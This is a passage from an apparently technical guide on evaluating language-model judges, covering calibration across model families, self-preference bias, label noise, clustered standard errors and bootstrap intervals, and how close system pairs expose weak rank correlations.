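| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

In both families, the larger chat model is better calibrated than the smaller one. Chat training raised accuracy but made calibration worse, so capability and calibration can move in opposite directions even at a fixed size. Comparing the 8-billion-parameter base Llama with the 70-billion-parameter chat Llama would wrongly suggest that size harms calibration, because the models also differ in chat training.

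Training could also affect discrimination. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a better model may judge arguments worse if its developer trained it harder to please users, and that safety training may make a model less willing to question widely accepted ideas.

Comparing models within a family removes some of these differences, but a family may have only four or five models, and its developer may not have trained them all the same way. Pooling families gives more models, but often still too few for the usual significance tests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8–12% of the time. The best evidence about size would come from training models of several sizes on the same data by the same method.

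### Problems with the answers and labels

When models judge their own answers, the base rate of correct answers and the mistakes differ from model to model. An accurate model can also look well calibrated simply because it is usually right, so these results belong in a separate set.

A judge may also treat an answer differently because it appears to be its own. In the study that compared base and chat models, presenting the same answer as the model's own rather than the user's raised the model's confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. For pairwise choices, the tester can use the control by Roytburg and colleagues, which replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's.

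Results from a shared pool still depend on which model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab found that their correlation nearly vanished when a different model wrote them. Using several answering models makes a result less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one model.

An answer's style can reveal its quality, as it may in LMCA. A tester can check for this by training a very simple program on length and word counts alone. If it predicts the labels about as well as the judges do, a good score is weak evidence that a judge understood the answers. Ghosh and colleagues used such a check on predictors that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether its sampled answers would disagree. For factual questions, these predictors seemed to work from the network's earliest layers, but in 9 of 11 cases they did no better there than a program that only counted words in the question. A tester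 can also compare only answers from the same source, so that recognising the source doesn't help.

Labels made by other models cause a different problem, because a judge can agree with the labeller by making the same mistakes. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that model judges agree partly because they share a preference for surface features, and that giving them the same rubric can inflate their agreement further. Recalibrating a judge on such labels would bring its scores closer to the labeller's, but not necessarily closer to the truth.

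A model's overall verdicts may not follow from its scores on individual criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four models compared answers on five criteria and overall. The criterion scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained, and about 90% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's when it didn't reason first. Converting the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, produced a smooth ranking that hid these inconsistencies.

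People should therefore label at least a sample of the answers. They can also check automatic marking. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 automatically marked answers and disagreed with five of the marks, all on correct maths answers marked wrong because of their formatting. The error rate was 2.5% overall, but 10% for the program that marked those maths answers.

Even random errors in the labels limit what a test can measure. If half of the answers are correct and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a judge that is always right and completely certain gets an AUROC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.05. Errors that all go in one direction are worse, because they favour judges that make the same mistake.

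Finally, some questions have too few answers to rank. In the first version of LMCA, many positions have only one rated critique or only bad ones. Sampling more answers makes a mix of right and wrong ones more likely. If a model solves a problem on 90% of its attempts, two attempts include both a right and a wrong answer only 18% of the time, while ten do so 65% of the time. A tester could keep only the questions with mixed answers for the ranking metric, but should still compute the Brier score on the whole pool, because the selection changes the base rate.

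### Uncertainty when answers share a question

Five right and five wrong answers to one question make 25 pairs, but these pairs are much less informative than 25 pairs from different questions. A judge that misunderstands the question may get most of the pairs wrong, and a single wrong answer that it scores too highly affects five pairs.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for this. Let $d_i$ be the difference between two judges' squared errors on answer $i$, $\bar d$ the average difference, and $n$ the number of answers. With each question $c$ as a cluster, it is

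$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

If the differences within a question tend to go the same way, they add up inside the brackets and the standard error grows, whereas unrelated differences mostly cancel out. Taking differences between judges on the same answers also removes some of the noise from easy and hard answers.

The correction for clustering can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

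For a quick estimate, the tester can multiply the ordinary variance by the design effect, $1 + \rho(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between differences within a question. Suppose the 1,000 answers scored by Judges X and Y come from 100 questions, with ten answers each, and the differences in squared error have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a $\rho$ of 0.3. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.0063, so X's lead of 0.02 after recalibration has a 95% interval from about 0.008 to 0.032. The design effect is 3.7, which raises the standard error to 0.012. The interval then runs from about −0.004 to 0.044, so X may be no better than Y.

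For pairwise accuracy and AUROC, it is easier to use a bootstrap that resamples whole questions, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does with clusters in general:

1. Draw as many questions as there are in the test part, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the answers to each question drawn, and compute the metric for both judges.
3. Record the difference between them.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

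To include the uncertainty in the recalibration curve as well, the tester can resample the fitting part separately and refit the curve each time.

Uncertainty estimates should also account for results that share judges or subjects. Afrin and Shihab's main experiment had 448 transfers from only eight judges and eight domains. They resampled both judges and domains, which gave their correlation of 0.25 an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. Treating the transfers as independent would have given an interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.34 and made the relationship look well established.

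Even with these methods, a small test gives imprecise results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals, including clustered ones, can be unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions, and favours a Bayesian model that accounts for the clusters.

### Why a wide range flatters a judge

A high correlation with human rankings doesn't mean a judge can tell similar systems apart. Suppose a judge's score for a system is the system's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points across the systems, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.96 with true quality. If the systems are closer together, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same judge's correlation is only 0.32. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that adding more varied systems can raise the correlation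 even if the judge struggles to separate the best ones.

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) compared eight automatic evaluations of chatbots with the ranking from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. They computed Kendall's tau over all pairs of systems, and then only over pairs whose automatic scores differed by less than the improvement that recent papers typically report. They set this threshold at 0.5 points for MT-Bench and 2 points for the others.

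| Evaluation | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| WildBench | 0.82 | too few pairs |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.87 means about 93% of pairs are in the same order as in the human ranking, and a tau of 0.20 means about 60% are. Xu and colleagues conclude that improvements of this size on such evaluations aren't meaningful.

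The low values are only partly due to the judges. Any imperfect judge does worse on close pairs, where the human ranking is also least certain, and some of the figures are probably based on few pairs. But a developer who wants to know whether a 2-point gain is real faces the same uncertainty whatever its source.

Part of the problem is that several of these evaluations compare every system with one fixed reference model. If the reference is much stronger than two systems, it beats both every time, so both score zero. Xu and colleagues tested this with human votes to rule out errors by a model judge. They ranked models using only the votes against one reference, then compared that ranking with the official Chatbot Arena ranking. Across ten references, the rank correlation (tau) ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. Using only some of the votes adds noise, but the reference with the most votes had the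 lowest tau. That reference, a preview version of GPT-4, is also AlpacaEval's standard reference.

Changing the reference didn't solve the problem for model judges. With 20 AlpacaEval references, grouped by strength, the average tau was 0.71 to 0.75 over all pairs but only −0.01 to 0.14 for pairs less than 2 points apart. WildBench, which combines three references, had a tau of 0.46 on such close pairs, compared with −0.43 to 0.00 for each reference alone. However, combining the references triples the number of comparisons, and WildBench had only 21 systems in common with Chatbot Arena. When Xu and colleagues spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several references, tau for close pairs stayed below 0.1.

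A test of judges should check how they score individual answers as well as how they rank systems, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends. It should also report pairwise accuracy separately for pairs with close ratings and pairs with distant ones. On LMCA, for instance, a tester could separate pairs of critiques that the expert rated 0.1 apart from those rated 0.5 apart. The closest pairs are informative only if several experts agree on which critique is better.
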